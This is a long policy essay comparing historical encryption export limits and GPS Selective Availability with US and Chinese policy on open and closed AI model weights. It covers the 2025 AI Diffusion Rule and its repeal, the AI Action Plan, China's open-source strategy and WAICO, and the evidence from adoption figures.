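*Imperfect Forward Secrecy* (Adrian, Bhargavan et al., 2019; first published in 2015) describes an attack called Logjam. An attacker between the browser and the server alters their opening messages so that the two use export-grade keys, even though both support stronger ones. The security of this kind of key exchange depends on a large prime number, and most of the vulnerable servers used the same prime. After a week of computation on that prime, the researchers could break a connection in about a minute. They could compromise connections to 7 percent of the million most popular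 websites. The security blogger Bassill notes that FREAK, an attack disclosed two months before Logjam, exploited the export-grade version of RSA, another method of exchanging keys.

Both attacks worked regardless of where the user lived. Fifteen years after the government stopped requiring weaker encryption for foreigners, the weakness remained in software that Americans also used.

### The error in the civilian GPS signal

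A GPS satellite continually broadcasts the time and its own position. A receiver works out its distance from the satellite by measuring how long the signal took to arrive, and with four satellites it can calculate where it is. *A Policy Direction for the Global Positioning System* (Pace, Frost and colleagues, 1995), a study for the White House, describes an encrypted military signal accurate to 20 metres or better and a civilian signal that was open to everybody and accurate to about 100 metres.

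Much of that difference was artificial. Under a policy called Selective Availability, the US military made the satellites' clocks appear to run slightly fast or slow. Light travels 30 metres in a ten-millionth of a second, so a tiny clock error was enough to shift the calculated position. A stationary user would see their position wander unpredictably, as Aviation Today's *The Real Reason Selective Availability Was Turned Off* (2000) explains.

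Civilian engineers found a way round this without breaking any code. If the false time makes a satellite seem 40 metres farther away than it is, a ground station at a precisely surveyed point can detect the error by calculating the true distance, then broadcast the correction by radio. Nearby receivers subtract 40 metres from their measurements. This technique, called differential correction, works because the same false time reaches every receiver, and it cut the error to 5–10 metres or less. It also removed natural errors, such as those from the upper atmosphere, so a corrected civilian receiver could be more accurate than one using an undegraded signal without correction.

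Parts of the US government built such systems themselves. The Coast Guard had a network for ships, and the Department of Transportation was developing one that would broadcast corrections to aircraft from satellites. Weeden (2025) observes in a history of GPS policy that one federal agency was paying to undo the work of another. The armed forces had also found the degraded signal inconvenient. In the 1991 Gulf War they had too few military receivers, so they bought more than 10,000 civilian ones and set the deliberate error to zero, according to the National Research Council's *The Global Positioning System* (1995).

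### Why the error ended in May 2000

The Defense Department argued that in the near term an enemy was more likely to use the uncorrected civilian signal than a corrected one. The National Research Council's committee thought it unsafe to rely on this, because correction stations were easy to set up and Russia's satellite system, GLONASS, did not degrade its civilian signal. The committee predicted that Selective Availability would “ultimately fail” and recommended jamming enemy receivers in a war zone.

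The Clinton administration adopted much of this plan in March 1996. It promised to end the error within ten years, which gave the military time to prepare, and to review the matter annually from 2000. It ended the error at the first review. In his *Statement on the Decision To Stop Degrading Global Positioning System Signals* (2000), Clinton cited assessments that the change would have minimal effect on national security, and said the military had shown it could deny GPS signals in a chosen region. The commercial case was also strong. The White House's *Improving the Civilian Global Positioning System (GPS)* (2000) counted more than four million users and projected that the $8 billion market would double in three years.

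Foreign competition probably contributed, though its effect on the timing is uncertain. The European Union had started its own system, Galileo, in 1999, and Aviation Today reported speculation that Clinton wanted to undercut it. If he did, he failed, and Weeden writes that American efforts to dissuade the Europeans only strengthened support for Galileo. In 2004 the two sides agreed to make their civilian signals work together while keeping the military ones separate.

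The United States gave up the degraded civilian signal but kept an encrypted military one. According to Weeden, this arrangement had a lasting drawback because the Defense Department, which wanted to be able to jam civilian signals, had little incentive to protect them. In 2024, false GPS signals were affecting more than 1,500 flights a day, mostly near armed conflicts.

### Where the comparison with AI breaks down

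The US government owned the GPS satellites, so it could change the signal for everyone at once. When it removed Selective Availability, the deliberate error in the civilian signal, receivers already in use became about ten times more accurate overnight. It could have restored the error just as easily until it began ordering satellites without the feature. Nobody can change every copy of a model's published weights in this way, and the same was true of exported encryption software. Hosted access is closer to GPS, because the operator keeps control of the model. Even so, owning the satellites did not preserve Selective Availability, because users could correct the error themselves.

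The civilian GPS signal contained everything needed for an accurate position, plus an error that users with a reference point could subtract. Users can also restore some weakened AI models, depending on how the developer weakened them. If a model was trained to refuse dangerous requests, fine-tuning can undo the refusals, but a smaller model, or one that never saw the dangerous material, has no hidden ability to recover. A state that wants its released models to stay weak should therefore leave the capability out rather than rely on refusals.

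Cheaper computing made freely exportable encryption easy to break and therefore useless, which forced the government to raise the limit on key length. Even so, 128-bit encryption remained out of reach of any search. In AI, cheaper computing leaves the released models as useful as before but makes the withheld ones cheaper to reproduce. Restrictions on AI should still be easier to maintain at first than those on encryption were, because a rival developer needs a great deal of computing power to train a frontier model, while foreign programmers could write a strong cipher with only published mathematics and some care.

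Key length is also a more exact measure than training compute. If keys are random and the cipher is sound, key length determines exactly how many guesses an attacker may need, and a 56-bit key will always have 72 quadrillion possible values. Training compute is only a proxy for capability, and the relation between the two shifts as methods improve. Regulators in the 1990s chose a poor limit even with an exact measure, and those who set a compute threshold for AI must also estimate how capable a model below it could be.

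## The United States in 2025: licences for closed weights, freedom for published ones

In July 2024 the National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the US Commerce Department, advised against restricting open-weight models for the time being. NTIA wrote its report, *Dual-Use Foundation Models with Widely Available Model Weights* (2024), under an executive order from President Biden. The agency argued that open weights let small companies, researchers, nonprofits and individuals build on earlier work. It recommended watching for risks without limiting the release of the kinds of model then available.

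The government would collect evidence, evaluate it and act on the result, and would keep the option of restricting some classes of weights later. NTIA considered the abilities of closed models a good guide to what open ones would be able to do in future, so it wanted early warning from audits of closed models that were ahead of the best open ones.

This plan depends on somebody testing the open models too. *Open-Weight AI Models Require Proportional Evaluation Approaches* (Paskov, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) reviewed how developers had evaluated 37 families of open-weight models released between the start of 2025 and April 2026. It proposed four approaches suited to the risks of open weights, and found that developers had used all four on only one family and none on most. Much of the evidence that NTIA wanted the government to act on therefore did not exist.

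### A licence for model weights

In its last week in office, the Biden administration imposed the first American export controls on AI models. The Bureau of Industry and Security, which runs the Commerce Department's export controls, explained its reasons in the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). It feared that advanced models would help non-experts make chemical or biological weapons, support cyberattacks and strengthen foreign armies and surveillance. It also expected models in trusted hands to improve health care and education.

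American export law lists controlled goods and technology in numbered classes. The bureau added class 4E091 for the weights of models trained with 10²⁶ operations or more, a threshold that China's draft catalogue also used in 2026. According to *The Parting Blow*, a commentary by the law firm ArentFox Schiff, the count included the main training run and any later training. Unless an exception applied, an exporter would need a licence to send such weights to any country or to transfer them between companies within a foreign country.

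Published weights were exempt, and so were unpublished ones that offered no more than people could already download. The effective threshold was therefore

T = max(10²⁶, N)

where N is the number of operations needed to train a model as capable as the most advanced published one, judged by an aggregate of widely used benchmarks. In January 2025 the leading American open-weight model was Meta's Llama 3.1, with 405 billion parameters, all of them active, and 15.6 trillion training tokens. The usual formula gives 6 × 405 billion × 15.6 trillion, or about 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. That is well under 10²⁶, so the fixed figure applied. Once N passed 10²⁶, the threshold would rise with it.

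N is hard to determine because developers differ in how much computing they need for the same result. DeepSeek-V3, which a Chinese company published in December 2024, has 37 billion active parameters and was trained on 14.8 trillion tokens, which took about 3.3 × 10²⁴ operations. That is less than a tenth of Llama's total, yet the two models scored similarly on many tests. A regulator who based N on the most efficient developer would set it far lower than one who based it on a typical developer. Companies could classify their own models or ask the bureau to classify them.

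### Country groups

The bureau sorted recipients by location and by where they or their ultimate parent companies were headquartered. The table simplifies the rules described in another law firm's guide, Gibson Dunn's *BIS Lays the Groundwork for Global and Metered Access to Frontier AI* (2025).

| Recipient's headquarters | Closed weights above the threshold | Published weights | Most advanced chips |
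|---|---|---|---|
| United States and 18 listed partners | No licence if stored securely outside embargoed countries | No licence | Generally no licence |
| Most other countries | Licence normally refused | No licence | Licence normally granted up to a national cap |
| China, Russia, other arms-embargoed countries and Macau | Licence normally refused | No licence | Licence normally refused |

The 18 partners included Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Britain and much of western Europe. Israel, Singapore and several members of NATO and the European Union, such as Poland, were in the middle group. The standard national cap for 2025 to 2027 was equivalent to about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips. ArentFox Schiff pointed out that India and the Solomon Islands would get the same amount.

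The Bureau of Industry and Security set demanding conditions for secure storage. It required server rooms without windows, and either a guard patrol at all hours or an alarm system with a 15-minute response. Operators also had to limit how fast data could leave through any interface connected to the weights. If the limit still allowed someone to extract the weights within six months, the interface had to be a narrow API secured against extraction. Extracting a one-terabyte file in six months takes a speed of about 63 kilobytes a second.

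The bureau also claimed authority over weights produced by foreign developers. If a developer trained a large closed model in a foreign data centre using advanced chips subject to US export rules, the weights needed an American licence to be sent to any other country. Nearly all advanced chips depend on some American software or technology, so Gibson Dunn concluded that few large closed models would fall outside the requirement. But the firm doubted that all foreign developers would learn of it or comply with it.

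### One closed model and one open model

Suppose an American company trains a model with 500 billion active parameters on 60 trillion tokens. That takes about 1.8 × 10²⁶ operations, which puts the model above the threshold.

If the American developer keeps the weights private, a Brazilian bank needs a licence to get its own copy, and the bureau reviews the application with a presumption of denial. A Japanese company can have a copy without a licence if it stores the weights securely, but the Tokyo branch of a Chinese company can't, because its parent is headquartered in China. The developer can still put the weights in its own secure data centre in Brazil and sell the bank hosted access from there. The bureau's conditions for approved data centres expressly permitted API access, whereas the 2026 order on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models also restricted foreigners' use of them.

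If the company publishes the weights instead, the Brazilian bank and the Chinese company can both download them without a licence. If this is now the best published model and N rises to 1.8 × 10²⁶, publication also ends the control on a competitor's closed model trained with 1.5 × 10²⁶ operations.

Developers could also build on the published model and keep the result private. ArentFox Schiff describes a limit on the additional training of 2.5 × 10²⁵ operations or a quarter of what the most advanced open-weight model required, whichever was higher. The limit in this example is 4.5 × 10²⁵, so a company could use more computing to improve the published model than Meta used to train Llama 3.1, keep the new weights secret and still export them without a licence.

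### Why the bureau exempted published weights

Published weights were exempt partly because American export regulations do not apply to published technology, and the government had come close to losing the argument over encryption source code in the 1990s. The exemption was also a policy choice. Milbank's *BIS Issues New Rule Expanding Controls on Export, Reexport and Transfer* (2025) attributes it to the government's “present assessment of the balance of risks and benefits”, which could later change. The bureau left closed models weaker than the best open one uncontrolled to limit the economic cost to their developers, according to Baker McKenzie's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule and Call for Comments* (2025), but it reserved the right to control them in future. A foreign government would in any case have little reason to steal a model weaker than one it could download.

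Critics object that the rule left the riskiest form of release, publishing the weights, unrestricted. The bureau had added a clause protecting “intentional publication of model weights, data, or code”, so owners were free to publish even the weights subject to the rule's strictest security. One of the bureau's main fears was that models would help non-experts make weapons. Such people can easily download published weights but are unlikely to get into a guarded server room.

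The same objection returned in August 2026, when the White House completed a voluntary framework for government review of new AI models. Tech Brew noted that the framework reportedly left out open-weight models. Forkast, a technology news site, complained that federal officials would examine a closed model's ability to carry out cyberattacks but not the same ability in an open one.

In January 2025, defenders of the exemption could fairly point out that no published model was known to have used more than 10²⁶ operations in training, so the exemption freed no known model that the threshold would otherwise have covered. An export licence is also poorly suited to controlling publication. Published weights reach everyone at once, so requiring a licence would in practice have meant banning publication, which would have revived the free-speech dispute from the encryption cases.

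The first part of this answer weakened as open models improved. ComplexDiscovery's *Open Weights, Open Questions* reports that independent evaluators placed Kimi K3, a Chinese open-weight model released in July 2026, near Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 on several benchmarks. An American ban on publication would have had little effect on a model that a Chinese company chose to release. The exemption was therefore reasonable in a rule meant to keep the best American models from rival governments, as long as American companies kept those models closed anyway, but the rule did very little to protect against terrorists and criminals.

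### Repeal before the rule took effect

Companies had until 15 May 2025 to comply with the AI Diffusion Rule, but on 13 May the Trump administration announced that it would rescind it. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits* (2025) records that the bureau told its officials not to enforce the rule and promised a formal notice and a replacement. The licence requirement for weights therefore never took effect in practice.

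The bureau's reasons were that the rule would have stifled American innovation with burdensome requirements and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-tier status. Both complaints were mainly about chips and the country groups, and neither concerned the treatment of open weights. The new administration went on to favour open weights more strongly than the old one had.

The repeal surprised some lawyers. Gibson Dunn had expected much of the framework to survive because the rivalry with China had not changed, and ArentFox Schiff had expected no early reversal from an administration full of China hawks. The administration kept older controls on chips, and on the day it announced the repeal, it warned companies that using Huawei's Ascend AI chips anywhere in the world could break American export rules.

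### The AI Action Plan and the export programme

In July 2025 the White House published *America's AI Action Plan*, which promoted open models while seeking to deny advanced technology to adversaries. The plan argued that open-weight models have strategic value because they could become global standards in business and academic research. It let developers choose between open and closed release. The government would help start-ups and researchers get computing power and encourage small businesses to adopt open models.

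There are practical reasons for that encouragement. Brookings' *Why Open-Weight Models Are Crucial for American AI Leadership* notes that a model running on a local device avoids the delay of contacting a distant server and keeps working when the network fails.

The plan relied mainly on hardware controls to deny technology to adversaries. It proposed checking where advanced chips were located, closing gaps in the controls on chipmaking equipment, and pressing allies to adopt matching rules. It also called for government evaluation of frontier models for national security risks and for helping developers protect their systems from theft, but it did not bring back the licence for closed weights.

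US limits on chip exports were also negotiable. In December 2025, President Trump agreed to let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. The H200 was well above the performance limit in earlier US rules. Withholding model weights protects a country less if it also sells its rivals the chips to train their own models.

An executive order issued on the same day as the plan created the American AI Exports Program. Groups of companies propose complete packages for foreign buyers, consisting of chips and data-centre equipment, data systems, AI models, security measures and applications. The government selects priority packages and can support them with loans, guarantees and diplomacy. Exporters must still obey existing export controls. In October 2025 the Commerce Department asked companies how it should design the packages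 and choose among them.

The order requires a package to include AI models but does not require open weights. An American company can therefore supply a foreign ministry with a closed model as a hosted service. A customer worried about being cut off may prefer a model it can download, but the package includes hardware and financing that do not come with a downloaded model.

### What American companies published and what they kept

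American developers published the weights of many models in 2025, but mostly not those of their strongest. In August OpenAI released gpt-oss in two sizes, about 120 billion and 20 billion parameters. Two days later it launched GPT-5, a more capable model, only as a hosted service. Google published Gemma 3, whose largest version had 27 billion parameters, and kept its main Gemini models on its own servers. Anthropic published no weights for its Claude models. Nvidia published its Nemotron models along with much of their training data.

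Meta had been the main American exception. In July 2024 its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, said that selling access to models was not Meta's business, so publishing Llama did not undercut its revenue. Meta released two Llama 4 models in April 2025 but held back Behemoth, the largest in the family. At the end of that July, Zuckerberg wrote that more advanced AI would raise new safety concerns and that Meta would have to be careful about what it published.

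That change came a week after the White House endorsed open models, which is good evidence that policy was not the main influence on Meta. Policy does not seem to have been the main influence on OpenAI either. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, announced plans for an open-weight model in March, before the Action Plan existed and after DeepSeek's success had put pressure on American companies. No American rule in force in 2025 required developers to publish or withhold their weights.

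Business models explain the pattern better. OpenAI and Anthropic earn money from access to their best models and would lose much of that income by publishing them. A smaller open model costs OpenAI less revenue and can attract programmers who might otherwise use a Chinese one. Nvidia sells chips to whoever runs a model, so it gains from both closed and open models, and free ones increase demand for its products. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, wrote in July 2026 that the world needs “both frontier closed models and frontier open models”, as SiliconANGLE reported.

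Huang was promoting an open letter supporting open weights, which Meta, IBM and Mozilla also signed. The letter, which Microsoft (2026) signed and published, argues that defenders need models as capable as those attackers use, and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. These are serious security arguments, but they also suit companies that sell chips and cloud computing. Anthropic's position fits its interests too. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, denied ever seeking a ban on open weights, according to the marketing firm SmarterX, and asked for compulsory safety testing of all sufficiently capable models, open or closed.

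Commercial motives do not fully explain which models companies publish. OpenAI tested gpt-oss for dangerous uses before publishing it, and might have withheld it if the results had been worse. A company usually has both safety and commercial reasons to withhold its strongest model, so outsiders can rarely tell which mattered more.

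## China's support for open-weight models, and the models its companies keep back

By the end of 2025, most of the strongest models that anyone could download were Chinese. On Chatbot Arena, a leaderboard on which users compare models' answers, Meinhardt and colleagues found 22 models from five Chinese developers ranked above gpt-oss-120b, the best American open-weight entry. Developers can game such rankings, but that is unlikely to explain so large a gap. The Chinese government encouraged these releases, but companies had started releasing open-weight models for their own reasons, and some of the same companies keep other models closed.

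### R1, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3

DeepSeek, a start-up that grew out of a hedge fund, published its R1 model on 20 January 2025. R1 had 671 billion parameters, 37 billion of them active, and worked through problems in written steps before answering. Its licence let anyone use, modify and redistribute it, whereas a month earlier DeepSeek had limited large-scale commercial use of its previous model, V3. DeepSeek also published smaller models of 1.5 to 70 billion parameters, which it had made by training Alibaba's Qwen and Meta's Llama to imitate R1. A week after the release, Nvidia lost more market value in a day than any company on the US stock market ever had.

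DeepSeek's efficiency alarmed investors. Kotasthane, Pai and Reddy (2026), in *Why Is China Giving Away Its AI Models?*, repeat the company's figure of $294,000 for training R1, but that covers only the last stage of the work. V3, the model R1 was built on, cost millions more.

Z.ai, formerly Zhipu, is a company spun off from Tsinghua University. It makes GLM-5.2, the model that Hugging Face's security team used after the break-in of July 2026. *Two Loops* (Luong, 2026), a paper for a commission that advises the US Congress on China, notes that the US government put Z.ai on its Entity List in January 2025. The list restricts American exports to named organisations. Z.ai kept publishing large models, including the 355-billion-parameter GLM-4.5 in July 2025.

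Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3 on 16 July 2026 and published its weights on 27 July, a day ahead of schedule, according to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026). K3 has 2.8 trillion parameters, nearly three times as many as Kimi K2, which Moonshot published a year earlier, and more than four times as many as R1. Scientific American reports that in Moonshot's own tests, K3 generally beat OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 but not Claude Fable 5.

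Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who now works at OpenAI, was surprised that Beijing still allowed the release of such a capable model. An engineer at Z.ai told Cheung and Wang that one reason might be that few people have the computing power to run such a model on a scale that would threaten China, and the United States, which does, already has stronger models. This is more reassuring about foreign states than about criminals, who can rent time on K3 from a hosting company, although the host can at least screen its customers.

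### From the Five-Year Plan to WAICO

The Chinese government supported open source before any of these models existed. It published its 14th Five-Year Plan, covering the years to 2025, in March 2021, according to CSET, a Georgetown University centre that translates Chinese policy documents. The plan encouraged institutions to publish their source code to speed up science and technology, according to The Strategist. This was a policy for Chinese software, and any benefit to other countries was incidental.

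In October 2023, China's Global AI Governance Initiative called for helping developing countries close the gap in AI. In August 2025, China's cabinet, the State Council (2025), issued its "AI+" plan for spreading AI through the economy. In it, the State Council promised to treat AI as "an international public good that benefits humanity", to push for open-source and accessible technology, and to cooperate with other countries on computing power, data and talent. It also promised to help countries of the Global South build their own AI capabilities.

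China's State Council wanted universities to count open-source contributions towards course credit and academic careers. It also wanted developers to produce open-source projects with international influence. A follow-up document for industry set the goal of a globally leading open-source ecosystem, as shown in CSET's *Implementation Opinions on the “AI + Manufacturing” Special Initiative*.

The “AI+” plan aims for more than 70 percent of the potential domestic market to be using AI agents and smart devices by 2027, and more than 90 percent by 2030. The promises to other countries include no budget, deadline or specific model.

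The World AI Cooperation Organization (WAICO) is an institution for carrying out those promises. Representatives of 29 countries, including Russia, Indonesia, Pakistan and Kazakhstan, signed its founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026. According to *Signing Ceremony of the Agreement* (2026), from China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, the agreement describes an independent intergovernmental body that promotes cooperation on AI and its safe and fair development. SESEC's *After the World Data Organization, China Unveils WAICO for Global AI Cooperation* reports that eight more countries joined soon afterwards, while the founders were still deciding who would lead the organisation. On 6 November, China became the first country to ratify the agreement, through the Standing Committee of the National People's Congress. Three days later Guo Jiakun, a Foreign Ministry spokesperson, said that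 WAICO had 38 founding members and would concentrate on practical cooperation and training for the Global South.

The 5,000 training places come to 1,000 a year for the whole developing world. Xi also promised in the Shanghai speech to build AI application centres for six regional groups, including the African Union and the Association of Southeast Asian Nations, and to bring a Chinese weather-warning system to 30 countries.

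Cheung and Wang compare WAICO to the Asian Infrastructure Investment Bank, which China set up a decade earlier, and suggest that WAICO offers access to models as the bank offers loans. The comparison is weak in one respect, because a bank can refuse a loan but anyone can download an open-weight model without joining WAICO. Members must therefore gain something else, such as training, equipment or the easier technology exports that China's Ministry of Commerce has offered them.

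Xi's slogan did not commit China to publishing any particular model. In *Will China Keep Its AI Models Open Source?*, Alex He finds no explicit commitment to open models in the conference chair's statement or the announcement of WAICO either. The chair's statement called an open-source ecosystem important for inclusive development but also asked governments to “respect enterprise's independent choices” on matters such as intellectual property.

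### Scarce computing power

DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, told investors in May 2026 that China had only 5 percent of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result, according to remarks that Cheung and Wang cite. Tang Jie, a co-founder of Z.ai, had said in January that the gap between Chinese and American models might not have narrowed at all.

The spending figures also show a large gap, though its size depends on which companies are counted. Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that Microsoft, Amazon, Meta and Google spent at least $350 billion on AI in 2025, while China's major cloud providers spent less than $40 billion, a ratio of nearly nine to one. Luong, who reports the estimate, lists the Chinese companies as Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu, SenseTime and Kingsoft Cloud, which leaves out ByteDance. Bank of America put Chinese spending at $98 billion. Using that figure would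 reduce the ratio to about 3.6 to one, but it would compare spending by all of China with spending by only four American companies.

Individual training runs differ even more. In Luong's comparison, xAI trained Grok 4 with about 5 × 10²⁶ operations, about 33 times the 1.5 × 10²⁵ that Alibaba used to train Qwen3-Max.

A company short of computing power can gain from openness in two ways. Outside providers can serve customers it lacks the chips to serve, as Kyle Chan argued about K3, so it gives up little revenue by letting them. It can also build on what its competitors publish. DeepSeek made one of its small R1 models from a Qwen model with 32 billion parameters, which saved it the cost of training one from scratch. The investor Kai-Fu Lee compares Chinese developers to a study group because they build on one another's public releases.

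Kotasthane and colleagues doubt that a shortage of chips for serving customers explains the releases. They say that training a model requires a fixed number of chips for weeks or months, while serving it requires more chips as the number of users grows, and they accept that American companies have far more chips for serving. But they point out that Chinese data centres have idle capacity, and that Alibaba, which has the most computing power in China, has published the most models, while smaller start-ups have often tried to keep theirs closed.

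Luong records that data centres in Gansu, Guizhou and Inner Mongolia were running at only 20 to 30 percent of capacity. But idle machines in a remote province do not help a start-up if they have the wrong chips, and Moonshot ran out of capacity in July 2026. Kotasthane and colleagues attribute a similar stoppage at DeepSeek in January 2025 to poor planning for a sudden rush, which may also explain Moonshot's shortage. Their example of Alibaba has become less convincing now that the company holds back some of its best models. The evidence best fits Kyle Chan's view that scarce computing power makes open release more attractive to Chinese companies but does not fully explain it.

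A new American rule may make the shortage worse. Chinese developers had used Nvidia chips in overseas data centres without importing them. According to the law firm Morrison Foerster, the United States has since 19 November 2026 required licences for advanced AI chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies. The Business Times, citing unnamed sources, reported that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses that access entirely. A foreign cloud company that runs K3 for its own customers should fall outside the rule, since it supplies no computing power to Moonshot. Losing access to overseas chips would therefore leave Chinese developers with fewer models to publish but more reason to let foreign companies host them.

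### Chips, trust, standards and offline use

Nvidia's position depends partly on CUDA, the software that programmers use to run models on its chips. When a developer publishes a model's weights, Huawei and other Chinese chipmakers can adapt their own software to the model without asking the developer. Liang told investors that Chinese products were rapidly eroding CUDA's advantage, but he also said that it took four Huawei chips to match one from Nvidia and that production was limited. Helping chipmakers only partly explains publication, because a developer could also give them the weights privately. Publication matters most to small chipmakers that could not arrange private access.

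These gains are mostly in running models rather than training them. *On China's open source AI trajectory* (Interconnects, 2025) predicted that leading Chinese developers would keep training on Nvidia and other Western chips for the foreseeable future.

Z.ai's flagship model was closed in 2024, but the success of R1 changed its leaders' minds. Li Zixuan, a product director at the company, said in an interview quoted by Cheung and Wang that a Chinese company has to be open to enter the American market because “people just don't accept your API”. Open weights address some of this distrust because an American company can run them on its own servers without sending data to Z.ai. However, the weights themselves can carry faults and political censorship. Luong cites a finding by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology that DeepSeek's models were more susceptible to cyber risks than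 comparable American ones.

Chinese writers also hope that models will spread Chinese technical standards. Zhang Huibin, a law professor in Chongqing, argues that countries that adopt Chinese models as a public good will naturally accept the standards and governance norms that come with them. Zhang calls this “using technology to carry rules” and thinks it is more persuasive than exporting rules alone. Cheung and Wang, who quote the argument, give no example of a country that has changed its rules in this way, and using the published weights does not require a country to do so.

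The last motive is use by the Chinese state itself. A hosted Chinese service keeps a ministry's data in the country and officials can inspect it, but its owner can still switch it off. Cheung and Wang conclude that government offices, banks and the armed forces can run a model offline and fine-tune it on classified data only if they have its weights. Meinhardt and colleagues cite a March 2025 report that at least 72 local government agencies had already put versions of DeepSeek's models into their systems.

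These uses require a copy of the weights, but not publication. A Chinese ministry could buy a private copy from a Chinese developer and install it on its own servers, without foreigners getting access. Offline use explains why the state wants strong domestic models that it can keep copies of, and publication is one cheap way to get them.

### What the adoption figures measure

Several counts show that Chinese open-weight models have spread quickly.

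| Measure | Result | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Downloads from Hugging Face, August 2024 to August 2025 | 17.1 percent from Chinese developers, 15.8 percent from American ones | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| New derivative models on Hugging Face, September 2025 | 63 percent based on Chinese models | Meinhardt and colleagues |
| Ten most downloaded models with over three billion parameters, 8 November to 8 December 2025 | Seven were Chinese | Luong |
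| Qwen family on Hugging Face, as stated in August 2026 | Over a billion downloads and 200,000 derivatives | Kotasthane and colleagues |
| Use of Chinese open models through OpenRouter | 1.2 percent in late 2024, nearly 30 percent in late 2025 | Kotasthane and colleagues |

Each download is one request for a file, so an automated system that fetches a fresh copy whenever it starts can add many downloads, while a company that downloads a model once and serves it to a million people adds one. The lead in the first row of the table is also narrow, and developers in neither country accounted for two thirds of that year's downloads.

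Derivatives are models that somebody has made from a published one and uploaded. They are better evidence of use because they take some work to make. But Luong's count includes copies that were only compressed to need less memory, as well as models trained for a new purpose. It also leaves out derivatives that companies keep private, which probably have the most commercial value.

OpenRouter lets programmers use many companies' models through one account. Its study covered 100 trillion tokens, so it measures actual use, and the rise it found is steep. But people who use such a service like to compare models and prices. The data exclude someone who talks to ChatGPT in OpenAI's app, or a hospital that runs Qwen on its own computer. A share of tokens also differs from a share of users, since one program working through a long task can use more tokens than thousands of people asking short questions.

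Singapore's national AI programme chose Qwen as the base for its flagship language model. The choice shows that a rich country with access to American services preferred a Chinese model for an important public project. Meinhardt and colleagues think it may also bring customers from across South-East Asia to Alibaba's cloud business. But Singapore holds the weights, and the arrangement gives neither Alibaba nor the Chinese government the power to take the model away or tell Singapore how to use it.

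Download counts are a poor measure of China's influence over foreign users. Open weights attract these users because they can run the models without depending on the supplier, but that independence also deprives China of a means of pressure. Users can replace Qwen when a better model appears, as many replaced Llama with Qwen. China gains more leverage where its companies supply the servers or chips that run the models. Huawei, for example, has marketed DeepSeek as part of its cloud services in South Africa and elsewhere in Africa, and a customer who relies on those servers can lose the service even though the weights are public. Judging influence would require knowing who hosts the models, on whose chips, and how hard it would be for users to move elsewhere, none of which Hugging Face records.

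### American proposals to ban or label Chinese models

Chinese models have spread inside the United States too. Martin Casado, a partner at the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz, gave The Economist a rough guess that there was an 80 percent chance that a start-up he sees was using a Chinese open model. Larger companies also use them. Luong cites Airbnb, which runs customer-service chatbots on Qwen.

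Cheung and Wang note that by July 2026, discussion in Washington had turned to banning open-weight models by country of origin or requiring labels that state it. The concerns included security and copying. After K3 came close to Fable 5 on important coding tests, Michael Kratsios, the White House's director of science and technology policy, accused Moonshot of large-scale distillation of American models. Kotasthane and colleagues mention that K3 has called itself Claude when asked what it is. This suggests distillation, but a model could also pick up the name from Claude's answers posted on the web.

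A ban could stop American cloud companies from hosting K3 and keep it out of government contracts, but existing copies would remain. American start-ups would bear the burden, because they would have to pay for closed models or use American open-weight ones.

Labels would be less burdensome, but a model's nationality is not always clear. DeepSeek's Llama-based R1 models, for example, are American models trained on reasoning examples from a Chinese one. An American start-up might also fine-tune Qwen, a Chinese model, and sell the result as its own product. A useful label would have to list every earlier model used to make the one being labelled, and developers who do not publish their training data could leave some out.

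### The flagships that stay closed

ByteDance keeps its main language models, the Doubao family, closed. But it published the most downloaded large model on Hugging Face in late 2025, a specialised video-captioning system fine-tuned from one of Alibaba's Qwen models. The company can therefore rank near the top among open models without publishing anything that competes with Doubao.

Alibaba has alternated between open and closed releases. It published most of the Qwen family but sold the trillion-parameter Qwen3-Max only through its API. It later kept Qwen 3.7 closed too. On 19 July 2026, Alibaba said the next version, Qwen 3.8, would be open.

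Chinese media described a dispute inside Alibaba in January 2026. The technical team wanted to publish all the weights, while managers prioritised API revenue. Cheung and Wang write that the disagreement may have contributed to the departure of Zhou Jingren, then chief technology officer of Alibaba Cloud. Moonshot was similarly divided. Its technicians told a visitor from The Strategist in May 2026 that the research team favoured open models because of what it could build with them, while the marketing team wanted the higher income from closed ones.

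Alibaba has good commercial reasons both to release its models and to keep them closed. Its chairman, Joe Tsai, says that open models benefit the company by increasing demand for Alibaba Cloud's services for training and running AI. The cloud division's revenue grew by 34 percent in the year to the September quarter of 2025, and Kotasthane and colleagues credit much of this to developers who use free Qwen models on Alibaba's paid servers. But competitors can also host published Qwen models, perhaps more cheaply, while customers who want a closed Qwen model have to get it from Alibaba.

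Liang argues that this danger is small for DeepSeek. Alex He reports that Liang thinks running a frontier model well is difficult and running it very cheaply is harder still, so a competitor who downloads the weights does not get DeepSeek's efficiency. That argument should hold for most companies, but it is weaker for a large cloud provider with better chips, and open release allows such providers to host the model. Moonshot evidently saw the risk with Kimi K2, whose licence required attribution from any business that used the model in a product with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue.

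Rising costs give the revenue teams more influence. According to The Strategist, the newsletter ChinaTalk noted in April 2026 that some Chinese developers had begun to keep their latest weights private, and concluded that these developers could not afford to train expensive models and give them away.

### Whether companies or the state decide

DeepSeek appears to have built its early models with little or no direct state support. Premier Li Qiang invited Liang to a government symposium only after V3 attracted wide attention. Interconnects judged in 2025 that AI had been a fringe issue for the central government until then, and that companies had probably chosen openness themselves to catch up with American competitors. Companies that turned to open models later also had commercial reasons. Z.ai did so because of R1, and Baidu, whose chief executive had been a leading advocate of closed models,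 published its Ernie 4.5 models in June 2025 under the same competitive pressure.

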